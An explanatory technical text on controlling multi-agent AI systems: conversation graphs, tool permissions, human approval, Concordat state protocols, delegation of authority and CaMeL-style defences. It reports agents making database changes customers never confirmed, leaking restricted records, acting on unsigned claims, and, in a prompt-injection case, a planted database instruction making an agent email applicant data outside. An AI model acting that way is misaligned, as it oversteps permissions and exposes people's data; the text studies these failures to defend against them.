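The declared graph contains every permitted transition between agents, and a run takes one path through it. In Microsoft's original version of the example, a generator lists ideas for reducing plastic waste, a reviewer comments on them and a third agent writes a summary. The reviewer's instructions are to give feedback or just write "APPROVE". In the published run, the reviewer did both, commenting on each of the 20 ideas, mostly with suggested improvements, and then writing "APPROVE". The software found the word and moved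 on to the summary instead of looping back to the generator, so the generator never acted on the suggestions. Because the software checks only whether the word appears, a reply such as "I can't APPROVE this yet" would also have passed.

The developer had fixed the edges here, but the reviewer's model selected which one to follow. Code can make the selection instead when the condition tests a fact, such as the script error in the earlier graph. Microsoft's *Understand agent orchestration* gives the example of a travel workflow that suggests other dates or places if no hotel rooms are available. A booking system could report directly whether rooms are available.

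### Graphs in version-controlled files

A developer can also define a graph in a data file, often in YAML, a text format for structured data. The framework reads the file and builds the graph from it. A simplified version of the example, not in any framework's exact syntax, could be:

```yaml
start: writer
edges:
  - {from: writer, to: reviewer}
  - {from: reviewer, to: publisher, when: {approved: true}}
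  - {from: reviewer, to: writer, when: {approved: false}}
```

A version-control system such as Git can record each change to the file, who made it and when. An edge from the writer straight to the publisher would show up as one added line, which a colleague could reject before the new graph goes into use. The team can also return to an earlier version if a change causes trouble.

A data file can't easily hold conditions written as code. AutoGen can export a team's configuration, but Microsoft warns that the export leaves out custom selection functions. A team loaded from such a file could therefore lack the rule that decided who spoke next. AG2 offers conditions written as data, such as a test for whether a named variable has a certain value, and can save them with the graph.

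Agent Framework supports both approaches. In April 2026, codehalwell's third-party guide *Microsoft Agent Framework* found that the package for declarative workflows was still in beta, although the core package had reached version 1.1.

A file also fixes only the graph and any instructions it contains. If the provider updates the model, the reviewer may approve different texts even though the file hasn't changed.

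### Tests of selection rules

In a 2023 pilot study, Wu and colleagues tested speaker selection on 12 tasks they had written. One task was to calculate the profit from buying 200 Apple shares at the month's lowest price and selling them at its highest, then save the result in a file. A group chat had a user proxy, an engineer, a critic and a code executor. One version of the selector's prompt presented the choice as a role-play game, while the other listed the roles, the conversation and the next speaker's task. They also tested a two-agent team.

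| | Two agents | Group chat, role-play prompt | Group chat, task prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, GPT-3.5-turbo | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Tasks solved, GPT-4 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| Average model calls, GPT-3.5-turbo | 9.9 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Average model calls, GPT-4 | 6.8 | 4.5 | 4 |

The role-play prompt did better with both models, but by only two or three tasks out of 12. Wu and colleagues write that it also led to fewer model calls than the task prompt, but their figures contradict this. `SelectorGroupChat` still uses a role-play prompt by default, although Microsoft's basketball example replaces it with one containing the instruction "select an agent to perform task".

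A model chose the speaker in both group chats, so the pilot can't show whether a fixed order would have done better. The controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026 in the previous section don't settle this either, because they mainly tested whether and how to divide work between agents. A direct test would keep the agents, tools and instructions the same, change only the selection rule, and include the selector's model calls in the cost.

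### Whether stronger models make fixed graphs unnecessary

The argument for letting a model choose the next speaker is that a capable model can respond to what happens, while a graph contains only what its developer foresaw. Models have also become better at following complicated rules. Microsoft advised that the selector's prompt could include a condition for each speaker when using GPT-4o, but should be as simple as possible for a small model such as Phi-4. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so more of the rules that once needed code may now work as instructions.

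But even a strong model can sometimes break an instruction. Suppose a service makes 10,000 runs a day and its selector skips the reviewer in one run out of 1,000. Ten unreviewed texts would go online every day, and a selector ten times as reliable would still let one through. The graph would let none through, provided the engine works correctly. A selector also reads the whole conversation, which may include web page text written to influence its choice, and a more capable model isn't automatically protected against that.

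The graph's advantage can still be small. If the reviewer wrongly approves a bad text in one run out of 50, the same service publishes 200 bad texts a day even with the graph. Improving the reviewer would then help far more than making the speaking order stricter.

Predictability matters more when a wrong turn could do more harm. If the searcher speaks before the planner, the run wastes a model call, but a publisher that speaks too early can release a false statement to the public. Developers can use code to choose the speaker at the few transitions that lead to publishing, paying or deleting, and let a model choose everywhere else. Stronger models justify leaving more of the harmless choices open, but they are a weak reason to remove a check that adds only one turn.

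## Roles and tool permissions

Speaker selection determines which agent acts next, and the *role specification* determines what that agent can do with its turn. A role specification is everything the developer fixes about one agent: its name, instructions, model, tools and human involvement. Some of these items ask the model to behave in a certain way, while others constrain what it can cause to happen. For the publisher in the earlier graph, they could be:

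| Item | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | "Publisher: puts finished texts online" | Software uses the name to deliver messages; a model that selects speakers reads both |
| Instructions | "Publish only texts the reviewer has approved" | Ask the model to behave this way |
| Model | A particular version of a language model | Software always calls this model, but models differ in how reliably they follow instructions |
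| Tool list | `publish_page`, `check_links` | Software runs only these tools for the publisher |
| Execution rules | Refuse pages that contain broken links | Software applies the test before it runs the tool |
| Human involvement | An editor must approve each page | Software waits for the editor's answer |

If the model doesn't follow its instructions, unapproved text can go online. But if it calls `delete_page`, which isn't on its list of tools, the software blocks the call.

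An agent's instructions and its tool list can look alike in a specification, and Microsoft says a YAML file for Agent Framework can contain both. Leaving `delete_page` out of the tool list enforces a ban on deleting pages, whereas writing "Never delete a page" in the instructions relies on the model to comply. Wu and colleagues warned in 2023 that "LLMs do not follow all the instructions perfectly" and that a system needs other mechanisms for the exceptions. Models have improved since then, but researchers have identified disobeying the role as one cause of failed multi-agent runs.

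A single tool definition can contain both guidance for the model and limits enforced by code. Microsoft's *Tool Use*, a tutorial for AutoGen 0.2, defines a calculator that takes two whole numbers and one of four operators. The description, "A simple calculator", helps guide when the model calls it. The function raises an error for any other operator. In the published run, the model wrote `232 - 32` where a number belonged. The software couldn't parse the request and returned an error, and the model tried again with 200.

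Restricting a model to a tool limits it to what the tool does, including the tool's mistakes. The calculator drops the remainder when it divides, so the run ended with 221,490 instead of 221,492.8. The tutorial lists this result as correct because its own check drops the remainder too.

### People in the conversation

In AutoGen 0.2, a person takes part through an agent, usually the user proxy. The setting `human_input_mode` determines when the software asks for input. The tutorial for AutoGen describes three values:

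- `NEVER`: the software doesn't ask anyone, and the agent replies automatically until a stop condition is met.
- `TERMINATE`, the default: the software asks only when a stop condition is met. The person can end the run or write a reply, which continues the run and resets the count of automatic replies.
- `ALWAYS`: the software asks before every reply. The person can write the reply, end the run or skip, in which case the agent replies automatically. The limit on consecutive automatic replies doesn't apply.

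The tutorial tests these modes with a game in which one agent has the number 53 and another tries to guess it. In `TERMINATE` mode with a limit of one automatic reply, the software answered the first guess, a person answered the second, and they kept alternating until the guessing agent got the number.

These modes control who writes a reply, not whether a person has approved an action. In the prime-number example, pressing Enter to skip a reply counted as consent, so someone who did it out of habit would approve every script. In `TERMINATE` mode, the user proxy would have run both scripts without asking, because no stop condition was met until the end. A developer who wants a person to check each script has to use `ALWAYS`.

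Wu and colleagues advise starting with `ALWAYS` and considering `NEVER` after the system works on a small scale. This is a good way to find common errors, but a few trial runs can't rule out rare ones. If one run in 100 produces a harmful script, the chance of seeing none in 50 trial runs is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Developers can also use different modes for different agents. An example in AG2's *Human in the loop*, which covers AG2 Classic, sets a human agent to `ALWAYS` and an AI agent to `NEVER`.

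### Proposing, approving and executing

Using a tool involves three separate rights. An agent *proposes* a call when its model writes a request with the function's name and arguments. A person or program *approves* the call by allowing the request to go ahead. An agent *executes* the call when its software runs the function.

AutoGen 0.2 has separate registrations for proposing and executing. The method `register_for_llm` tells an agent's model about the function, and `register_for_execution` gives an agent the function itself. A shortcut does both at once:

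```python
register_function(
    calculator,
    caller=assistant,
    executor=user_proxy,
    description="A simple calculator",
)
```

The assistant can now propose calculations but relies on the user proxy to run them. AG2 Classic kept this arrangement and requires the executor to speak directly after the agent that proposed the call, so the choice of executor also restricts speaker selection. If the conversation graph has no edge from the proposer to the executor, the tool can't run.

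Neither registration adds an approval step. In the calculator example, the user proxy has no model and never asks a person, so it runs every request it can read. Two agents take part in each call, but neither decides whether the calculation should happen. That is harmless for a calculator, but the same few lines of code could register a function that sends money.

Limiting the list of tools that a model receives isn't complete protection either, because the model can still write a call to a tool that isn't on the list. The software that executes the call has to check whether the agent that proposed it is allowed to use that tool. Suppose a user proxy can execute `read_file` and `delete_file`, but only an administrator agent is supposed to propose deletions. If the user proxy checks only whether it can execute the function, it will delete a file for any agent whose model writes a valid call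 to `delete_file`.

AutoGen's chess program shows how code can approve tool calls. In the course lesson *Tool use and conversational chess*, both players may propose calls to `get_legal_moves` and `make_move`, and the board agent executes them. Wu and colleagues' board agent checks each move against the rules before accepting it, so a player's model can't make an illegal move even if it proposes one. A fixed list of permitted moves couldn't replace this check, because a rook that is free to cross the board now may be blocked one turn later.

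### Approval and middleware in current frameworks

In Microsoft Agent Framework, a single agent usually proposes and executes its calls, and the developer marks the tools that need approval:

```python
@tool(approval_mode="always_require")
def publish_page(page_id: str) -> str:
    ...
```

According to Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, when the model proposes a call to a tool that requires approval, the run ends without executing the function and returns an approval request with the function's name and arguments. The application shows this request to a person and passes the answer back in a new run, which executes the function only if the person approved. Microsoft says all the ready-made orchestration patterns in version 1.0 support approvals.

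Microsoft Agent Framework makes the function wait for an answer but doesn't guarantee that a person gives it. One of Microsoft's examples sets the variable `user_approval` to `True`, with a comment that a real application would ask the user. Ravi Chaganti's *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* notes that a separate authorization system can also decide.

The developer also has to choose which tools need approval. In a comment in its complete example, Microsoft recommends `always_require` for production and says it set `never_require` for a simple weather tool only to keep the example short. Requiring approval for every tool could produce so many requests that people stop reading them. They have to read closely for tools such as `run_bash`, which runs any command on the computer and requires approval in an example from Microsoft (2026). The tool's name is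 the same whether the command lists files or deletes them, so the person has to understand the command itself.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, is getting a similar control. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a setting for each tool and agent that pauses calls regardless of the agent's instructions. The feature, still in development in September, will let a person approve the call, deny it or "approve for the session". The last option saves time but presumably also covers later calls with different arguments. Someone who approves an email to a colleague for the session may not get to review a second email to a customer.

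Code can make some of these decisions without a person. In Microsoft's *Agent Middleware*, *function middleware* is code that runs between the model's request and the function. It receives the function and its arguments, after the framework has validated them, and can change the arguments, replace the result or prevent the call. In outline, a limit on refunds could look like this:

```python
async def refund_limit(context, call_next):
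    if context.function.name == "refund" and amount(context) > 100:
        context.result = "Refused: over the $100 limit"
        return
    await call_next()
```

The function runs only if the middleware reaches the last line. A customer can try to persuade the model that a larger refund is justified, but the model cannot change the limit.

Code enforces the test the developer wrote, which may differ from the rule the developer intended. The refund limit applies to each call, so three refunds of $90 would pass. In one of Microsoft's examples, a security check blocks any message containing "password" or "secret". It would block a customer's question about how to change a password but allow a request for someone's login code.

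A developer can register middleware on an agent, so that it applies to every run, or add it to a single run only. Microsoft warns that ending the tool-calling loop from .NET middleware may leave a call without a result in the chat history, which can make that history unusable in later runs.

### A model as the approver

A second model can approve the call instead of a person, who is slow, or code, which can only test what a developer can define precisely. Wu and colleagues did this in 2023 in their version of OptiGuide, a program that answers questions about supply chains. A user might ask what would happen if one supplier could no longer ship to a particular coffee roastery. The Commander agent passes the question to the Writer, which writes code to calculate the answer. The Commander then asks the Safeguard whether the code is safe. If it is, the Commander runs the code and asks the Writer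 to explain the result. If not, the code goes back to the Writer with information about the problem.

The workflow requires the Safeguard to clear code before it runs, but the Safeguard relies on a model's judgement, so it may clear dangerous code.

Wu and colleagues compared using separate agents to write code and check its safety with using a single agent for both. On 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, the F1 score for identifying unsafe code was 8% higher with separate agents when using GPT-4 and 35% higher when using GPT-3.5-turbo.

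F1 combines precision *P*, the share of flagged scripts that are really unsafe, with recall *R*, the share of unsafe scripts that the checker flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The F1 score doesn't show how many unsafe scripts get through. Suppose a test set has 50 unsafe scripts. A checker that flags all 50, plus 25 safe ones, has a precision of about 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. A checker that flags 40 of them, plus 10 safe ones, has the same F1, with precision and recall both at 0.8, but it lets ten unsafe scripts through. For a safety check, recall usually matters more than precision.

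The experiment provides some evidence for having separate agents write and check code. A model that has just written a script may be less inclined to find fault with it. But a single agent could also check the script in a second model call, with new instructions and only the script as input, and the comparison doesn't show whether this would have worked as well. The gain was also much smaller with the stronger model, so the 2023 figures are weak evidence of how much a separate Safeguard would help today's models.

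### Tools discovered during a run

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that connects AI applications to outside programs, called servers, that offer tools, lets agents find and use tools that didn't exist when their developer wrote the role specification. The application sends a `tools/list` request and receives the tools that the server currently offers. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specifies that a server that has declared support for change notifications should send one when its list changes.

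A rule that permits every tool on a server also permits any tool its operator adds later. For example, a developer might connect a support agent to a ticket server that offers `search_tickets` and `read_ticket`, and permit everything on it. If the server later adds `delete_ticket`, the agent can delete tickets, although nobody has changed its code, instructions or permissions.

Servers already change their tool lists during a session. The forum thread *MCP*, about the code editor Cursor, describes servers that offer only a login tool at first and add others once the user has logged in. Other servers add tools for the type of project they detect, or begin with one tool that lists what else is available. These designs shorten the model's input by leaving out descriptions of tools the user may never need.

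A draft of the next Model Context Protocol specification limits how a server's tool list may change. The list may change over time and may depend on what the user is authorized to do, but it must not change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. That seems to rule out a server that adds tools in response to an agent's first tool call, but the server's operator could still add `delete_ticket` later.

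The developer can instead list the permitted tools by name and block all others. In the example, `delete_ticket` would stay unavailable until someone added it to the list. But the server could still change what `read_ticket` does. Software can save each tool's definition and require new approval if it changes, though this wouldn't detect a change if the server ran different code under the same definition.

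A permission rule also can't rely on how a server describes its tools. A server can attach *annotations* that describe a tool's behaviour, for example that it only reads data, but the March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires applications to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The requirement for human approval is weaker. The November 2025 version says there "SHOULD" always be a person who can deny a tool call, which in technical standards is a recommendation. An application can therefore follow MCP without asking anyone, and the developer then has to add the approval step. Chaganti points out that Agent Framework lets developers set an approval mode for a whole MCP server.

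### Permission that depends on the state of the conversation

A fixed tool list can't express a rule such as "check the customer's identity before paying a refund", because both tools have to be on the list and the rule concerns their order. In the formal model, `allow` therefore takes the transcript as well as the agent and the tool call.

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, presents a Python library of the same name that enforces such rules. The developer writes an agent and declares in which state of the conversation each tool is available and which state comes next. Together, these declarations form a protocol:

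P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ)

Here S is a finite set of states, A is a finite set of actions, s₀ is the state where a session starts, and F is the set of final states. The function δ takes a state and an action and returns the set of possible next states. An action is allowed in a state if δ is defined for that pair. If there are several possible next states, the action's result can determine which one follows.

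Sikaroudi's main example is an agent that handles refunds:

| State | Allowed action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | `verify_identity` | verified, or denied if the check fails |
| verified | `propose_refund` | awaiting approval |
| awaiting approval | `approve_refund`, which a person decides | refunded or denied |
| refunded | None | None (final) |
| denied | None | None (final) |

In the first row, δ(start, `verify_identity`) = {verified, denied}. The model can't propose a refund in the start state, no matter how urgent the customer says it is.

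Concordat accepts a protocol only if it meets five conditions:

1. There is at least one final state.
2. Final states allow no actions.
3. Every action that is allowed in a state leads to at least one next state.
4. Every state can be reached from the starting state.
5. Every state can reach a final state.

If a developer added an "on hold" state with no way out, the protocol would fail the fifth condition. Concordat would reject the agent as soon as Python read its definition, before any customer used it.

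The fifth condition guarantees that a way to finish always exists, but the model may not take it. If the refund agent had a tool for looking up orders that led back to "verified", the protocol would still be valid, and the model could keep looking up orders. The protocol also doesn't compare the amount in `propose_refund` with the amount in `approve_refund`, so the developer has to write that check inside the functions.

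Concordat gives the model only the tools allowed in the current state. If the model requests a tool that isn't allowed, it gets an error message and the function doesn't run. Concordat also turns off parallel calls, so each call is based on the state the previous one produced. When a step needs a person's decision, the model can only request it, and a separate function supplied by the application, called the approver, returns it.

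In the first live run, changing the tool list between turns unexpectedly led the model to treat an earlier result as unreliable, because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi added an explanation to the instructions and had the software list the allowed actions after each result.

### Splitting budgets

The refund agent also has a budget of 50,000 tokens and ten tool calls. Concordat deducts each model response and tool call from this budget and ends the run when either amount reaches zero. A developer can also set a limit in dollars, but the application has to supply the costs because Concordat has no data on the models' prices.

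When an agent passes work to another agent, Concordat moves part of the budget instead of copying it. Suppose the refund agent has used 8,000 tokens and two calls, and gives a second agent 20,000 tokens and four calls. The refund agent then has 22,000 tokens and four calls left. Together, the two agents can't use more than the original budget. This partly fixes the problem in the earlier mathematics example, where a limit on the student's conversation didn't apply to the expert's. Anything limited for the first agent must also be limited for the second.

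Version 0.0.3 of Concordat accepted negative amounts in this calculation, so an agent that gave away −10,000 tokens would have gained 10,000. It also kept running after the dollar budget was used up. Sikaroudi fixed both errors in version 0.0.4.

### Extending an agent safely

Several teams in a company may adapt one approved refund agent. In Python, a team can do this by writing a *subclass*, which inherits the agent's tools and can add others. Without further checks, a team could add a tool that goes straight from "start" to "refunded".

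Concordat compares the subclass protocol with the original. Every final state of the subclass must also be final in the original. In every possible run of the subclass, the actions that the original also has must form a sequence that the original allows. Whenever the subclass enters one of the original's states, the original must be able to be in that state at the same point in that sequence. A person must still decide any step that a person decides in the original.

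To check this, Concordat goes through the subclass's states and tracks which states the original could be in at each one. For example, a subclass might add a tool, `instant_refund`, that leads from "start" to "refunded". Both protocols begin at "start". The original has no `instant_refund`, so it stays there while the subclass moves to "refunded". The two states don't match, so Concordat rejects the subclass. An added tool that looks up an order and leaves the state at "verified" would pass, because both protocols would still be in that state.

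The check covers the names and order of states and actions, but not what the new functions do, so someone still has to review each new tool. If a team added a tool called `goodwill_payment` that was available at "start" and left the state unchanged, the tool would pass even if its code sent the customer $500.

### The airline experiment

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer who talks to the agent. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to the database, such as a cancellation, and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making it. A task is passed if the database ends up in the expected state and the agent has told the customer the required information.

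The benchmark's standard agent could use all its tools throughout, and its instructions contained the policy. The Concordat agent had two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". It could look things up in either state but could change the database only in "confirmed". A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" put the agent in "confirmed", and any other customer message returned it to "chatting".

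The benchmark's simulated customers normally confirm readily. When they did, neither agent broke the rule in the runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, and each passed 44 of 50 tasks. Sikaroudi then put the agents under pressure by instructing the customers to refuse the first request for confirmation, for example by telling the agent to just do it and stop asking, and to say yes only if the agent asked again.

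| Under pressure | Haiku 5.5, standard | Haiku 5.5, Concordat | gpt-4.1, standard | gpt-4.1, Concordat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-runs | 128 | 128 | 50 | 50 |
| With an unconfirmed change | 29 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Passed | 112 | 105 | 20 | 22 |

The standard agent broke the rule in 23% of task-runs with Haiku and 26% with gpt-4.1. The Haiku figures combine three rounds of the 50 tasks, excluding those that either agent failed to complete.

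τ-bench missed most of the violations that Sikaroudi compared with its scores. In the first Haiku round under pressure, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks and still passed eight of them. The customer had wanted the change, so the database was correct at the end even though nobody had confirmed it. Other violations did cause errors. In one gpt-4.1 run, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and refused to confirm. The standard agent then created a booking that the customer had never asked for. The Concordat agent asked again, got a yes and made the right change.

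As Sikaroudi points out, the Concordat agent could only score zero, because the experiment used the same keyword test to unlock the tools and to identify unconfirmed changes. The standard agent's violations are stronger evidence. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of its flagged changes and found that all but two were refusals or confirmed nothing. In the other two, the customer had said "go ahead". Counting these as consent would lower the gpt-4.1 figure from 13 tasks to 12.

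Concordat's effect on task success is uncertain. With Haiku, 13 task-runs succeeded only with the standard agent and six only with Concordat, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.17). In 11 of those 13, the Concordat agent had transferred the customer to a human employee after repeated refusals. The software had prevented the forbidden action, but what the model did instead still depended on its instructions. Sikaroudi then added instructions telling the agent to ask again after a refusal and not to treat it as a reason for a transfer. The next test, with gpt-4.1, showed no clear difference in success (p = 0.80), but because the model had changed along with the instructions, it is unclear how much the instructions helped.

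The standard agent didn't get these instructions. It would be fairer to tell it, too, that "just do it" isn't a confirmation, and then count the remaining violations. The pressure tests also covered only one set of tasks and two models, one of them from April 2025. The more capable Claude Opus 5.5 completed 20 tasks without making an unconfirmed change, but the customers in those tasks were cooperative.

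The keyword test would also accept "yes, but not that one" as confirmation. Once a customer says yes to a new seat, every tool that changes the database, including the one that cancels the booking, becomes available until the customer's next message. Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use. The button would have to approve only one specific call and its arguments, as an approval request in Agent Framework does, so that agreeing to the seat wouldn't also permit a cancellation.

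## How authority passes from one agent to another

A tool list limits the tools an agent can use itself. But an agent that can instruct other agents can also cause their tools to run. An agent's *effective tool set* contains every tool it can cause to be used, directly or through agents it can reach. If *T*(*b*) is the tool list of agent *b*, and *R*(*a*) contains agent *a* and every agent it can reach, then

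*E*(*a*) = ⋃ *T*(*b*), for all *b* in *R*(*a*).

Suppose a company uses three agents to handle job applications. The database agent can call `query_sql`, and the notification agent can call `send_email` and `send_slack_message`. The orchestrator has no tools of its own, but it can call the other two agents.

| Agent | Own tools | Effective tool set, counting calls | Effective tool set, counting calls and replies |
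|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | None | All three | All three |
| Database agent | `query_sql` | `query_sql` | All three |
| Notification agent | `send_email`, `send_slack_message` | `send_email`, `send_slack_message` | All three |

The orchestrator can cause all three tools to be used, but someone who checked only the tool lists would miss this. The last column is larger because it also includes influence through replies. For example, the database agent can't call the notification agent, but its reply may affect what the orchestrator asks the notification agent to do.

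*Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, makes the same distinction for ordinary programs. A program's *permissions* are what it may do directly, while its *authority* also includes the effects it can have through other programs. An analysis of the connections alone can rule out an effect but can't confirm that it is possible. The last column therefore lists the effects that the connections don't rule out, and knowing how the agents behave can rule out some of these. For example, if code lets the notification agent write only to employees, the orchestrator can't cause an email to be sent to a stranger.

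Dividing tools between agents protects less than it seems to. An agent that reads web pages and has no payment tool may still cause a payment if its replies reach an agent that can pay. In a group chat where every agent reads every message, each agent could indirectly trigger any tool in the chat.

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it saved usage statistics. Users could name a file for its debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so it let the compiler overwrite the company's billing records.

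The compiler got its authority from both the user and the operating system, and had no way to indicate which one a particular write relied on. The notification agent has the same problem. The developer gives it permission to send email, but the orchestrator specifies what to send and to whom. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) puts it this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The mail server receives valid credentials no matter who wanted the email.

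Agents make the problem harder in some ways. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the text it reads. A harmful request can also arrive inside a document or an email instead of as an explicit command.

Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had none for the billing file couldn't pass one on. Miller and Shapiro show the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. `cp` receives the names of two files, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. `cat`, with its input and output redirected, receives two files that are already open and needs nothing else. Similarly, the notification agent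 would receive a reference that permits one Slack message to one person. In the literature they reviewed, Surapani and colleagues found no framework that enforces this approach all the way from the user to the tool.

Other proposals narrow authority as it passes down the chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for narrower permissions at each delegation, and *CAPMAS* (2026) would allow only privileges that every agent in the chain has. Applying the *CAPMAS* rule to tool lists would break the example system, because the orchestrator has no tools. For the rule to work, the orchestrator would need the privilege of having an email sent without having the tool that sends it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) warns of workers that create new agents with broader tool access, or keep a working access token after the user has cancelled the task.

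### Leaks without an attacker

An agent that acts for others can misuse its authority even if nobody is trying to trick it. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested ten models in simulated company workflows in which one agent asked a specialist agent for information on someone else's behalf. The specialist could read records that this person was not entitled to see. Restricted information reached the person in 70 of 90 runs, and every model leaked at least once. The specialist could have asked what the person was allowed to see, but it never did. The agent that made the request passed on 70 of the 73 disclosures it received.

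In the runs about personnel records, salaries never reached the person, but performance ratings did in 21 of 30. The models apparently treated some restricted fields as confidential and not others. Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow so that the request carried the person's verified permissions. In 20 new runs with one model, nothing leaked and the person still got a response every time. The improvement is large, though 20 runs can't rule out occasional leaks.

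Checks at the tool can stop requests that models should not have made. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents claims that lacked valid signatures. Nemotron 3 Super still requested the protected action in 52.1% of trials, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 54.2%. Code in front of the tool checked the signatures and blocked all of these requests, as designed.

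A claim with a valid signature can still be false. Zhu and colleagues define the *authority cut* as the smallest number of signers an attacker must control to get a false claim past the check. The authority cut is two if a payment needs two of three signatures, and one if any single manager can approve it.

### How data becomes an instruction

When the orchestrator calls the notification agent, its message takes the place of a user's instruction. If that message includes a summary of the job applications, text that a stranger typed into an application form may become part of an instruction to an agent that can send email. This can happen even when the orchestrator and the database agent work as designed and control stays on the permitted edges of the conversation graph.

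Authority passes easily from one agent to another because the transcript holds instructions and data in the same form. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes tool calls as the result of a model's inference over everything in its context, including retrieved documents and messages from other agents. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) found that untrusted content could redirect systems built with several frameworks, including AutoGen, and classed this as a confused-deputy problem.

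Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two graphs. A *delegation graph* records who gave authority to whom, and a *provenance graph* records where content came from and where it can flow. Before a tool runs, software should check that the agent has the necessary authority and that the content behind the request is allowed to trigger the use of that authority. A conversation graph shows how control passes, which isn't enough information for either check.

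### CaMeL for a single agent

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced a defence called CaMeL in 2025. It separates the choice of actions from the reading of untrusted data. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe it, a CaMeL agent has three parts:

- A *planning model* reads the user's instruction and the descriptions of the tools, but never the tools' results. It writes a Python program that calls the tools.
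- A *quarantined model* reads untrusted data, for example to summarise it, and has no access to privileged tools.
- An *interpreter* runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and checks security policies at each tool call.

If a user asks the system to email a colleague a summary of meeting notes, the planning model writes a program that fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them and emails the result. An instruction hidden in the notes may spoil the summary, but it can't make the program send another email.

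*Control-flow integrity* means that an agent's tool calls can follow only a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. The plan may contain branches, and untrusted data may influence which one the program takes. For instance, a program could send a reminder only if the notes mention a deadline. False notes could trigger that reminder, but they couldn't add a branch that the planning model hadn't written.

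Control-flow integrity doesn't protect the data inside a permitted call. If the program takes the recipient's address from the notes, someone who can edit the notes can change where the email goes. CaMeL's policies are meant for such cases. One could block an email containing private data unless the recipient is authorised to read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that permits email, which would let through a plausible message containing sensitive data. It also criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python, because features such as dynamic typing make it hard to analyse a program before it runs.

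### Why secure agents don't make a secure system

In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues argued that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't carry over to a system in which each agent uses CaMeL separately. They define a *hierarchical agent-as-tool system* as

M = (A, H, T),

where A is the set of agents, H is a tree that shows which agent may call which, and T is the set of tools. The user gives instructions only to the agent at the top. Every other agent has one parent, which it treats as its user. The system as a whole has control-flow integrity if all its tool calls follow a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information.

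The three agents from the beginning of this section form such a system. If a user asks for a summary of the applicants to go to a colleague called Julie, the orchestrator's planning model might write:

```python
records = database_agent("Get the applicants' details.")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these records.", records)
notification_agent(f"Send Julie this on Slack: {summary}")
```

The first two lines are safe, because no planning model sees the records or the summary. The third line puts the summary into the notification agent's instruction, where that agent's planning model reads it as if it came from a trusted user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this shift from untrusted to trusted data *boundary laundering*. They tested a similar system with GPT-5.2 and an instruction planted in the database. The planted instruction didn't change the programs of the orchestrator or the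 database agent, but it added a step to the notification agent's program that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

Their general argument rests on an *expressivity assumption* with two parts:

1. For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
2. For any two tools of an agent, some instruction makes it call one and then call the other with arguments that depend on the first result. The two tools may be the same, and other agents count as tools.

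The second part must hold for any arguments in the first call. From this assumption, Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that any system with two or more agents lacks control-flow integrity if even one of its tools can return untrusted data.

The proof starts with an agent that has a tool that returns untrusted data. If the agent has a child, some instruction makes it call the tool and then instruct the child based on the result. If it has no child, it has a parent, and some instruction makes the parent call the agent, receive the untrusted result and call the agent again with an instruction based on that result. In both cases, the plan of the agent that receives the new instruction depends on untrusted data.

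The conclusion is only that a dangerous user instruction exists. It doesn't imply that every task is dangerous or establish how often a model will obey text planted in its instruction. The assumption can also be false for a particular system. For example, if a child agent accepts only a number from its parent, the parent can't pass it a paragraph from a web page.

Using CaMeL on each agent still blocks some attacks. In a different setup, an attack could succeed only if public data made a database agent query a private database as well. With CaMeL, this failed in all five trials, because the data couldn't add a query to that agent's plan. Five trials are very few, but the result is what we would expect from CaMeL's design.

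### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, *multi-CaMeL*, changes how one agent calls another. The call has one argument for the instruction and another for data, so the third line of the program becomes:

```python
notification_agent(
    message="Send Julie the text in `summary` on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary},
)
```

The notification agent's planning model reads only `message`. Its program can fetch the summary with the function `get_variable` and send it without showing the text to the planning model.

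The parent's planning model has instructions to use the two arguments correctly, but the guarantee holds even if it doesn't, because the interpreter enforces the rule that `message` must not depend on any tool result. An agent therefore can no longer base another agent's instruction text on untrusted data, which the proof relied on being possible. The interpreter also keeps the record of where each value in `variables` came from, so the child agent can apply the same security policies.

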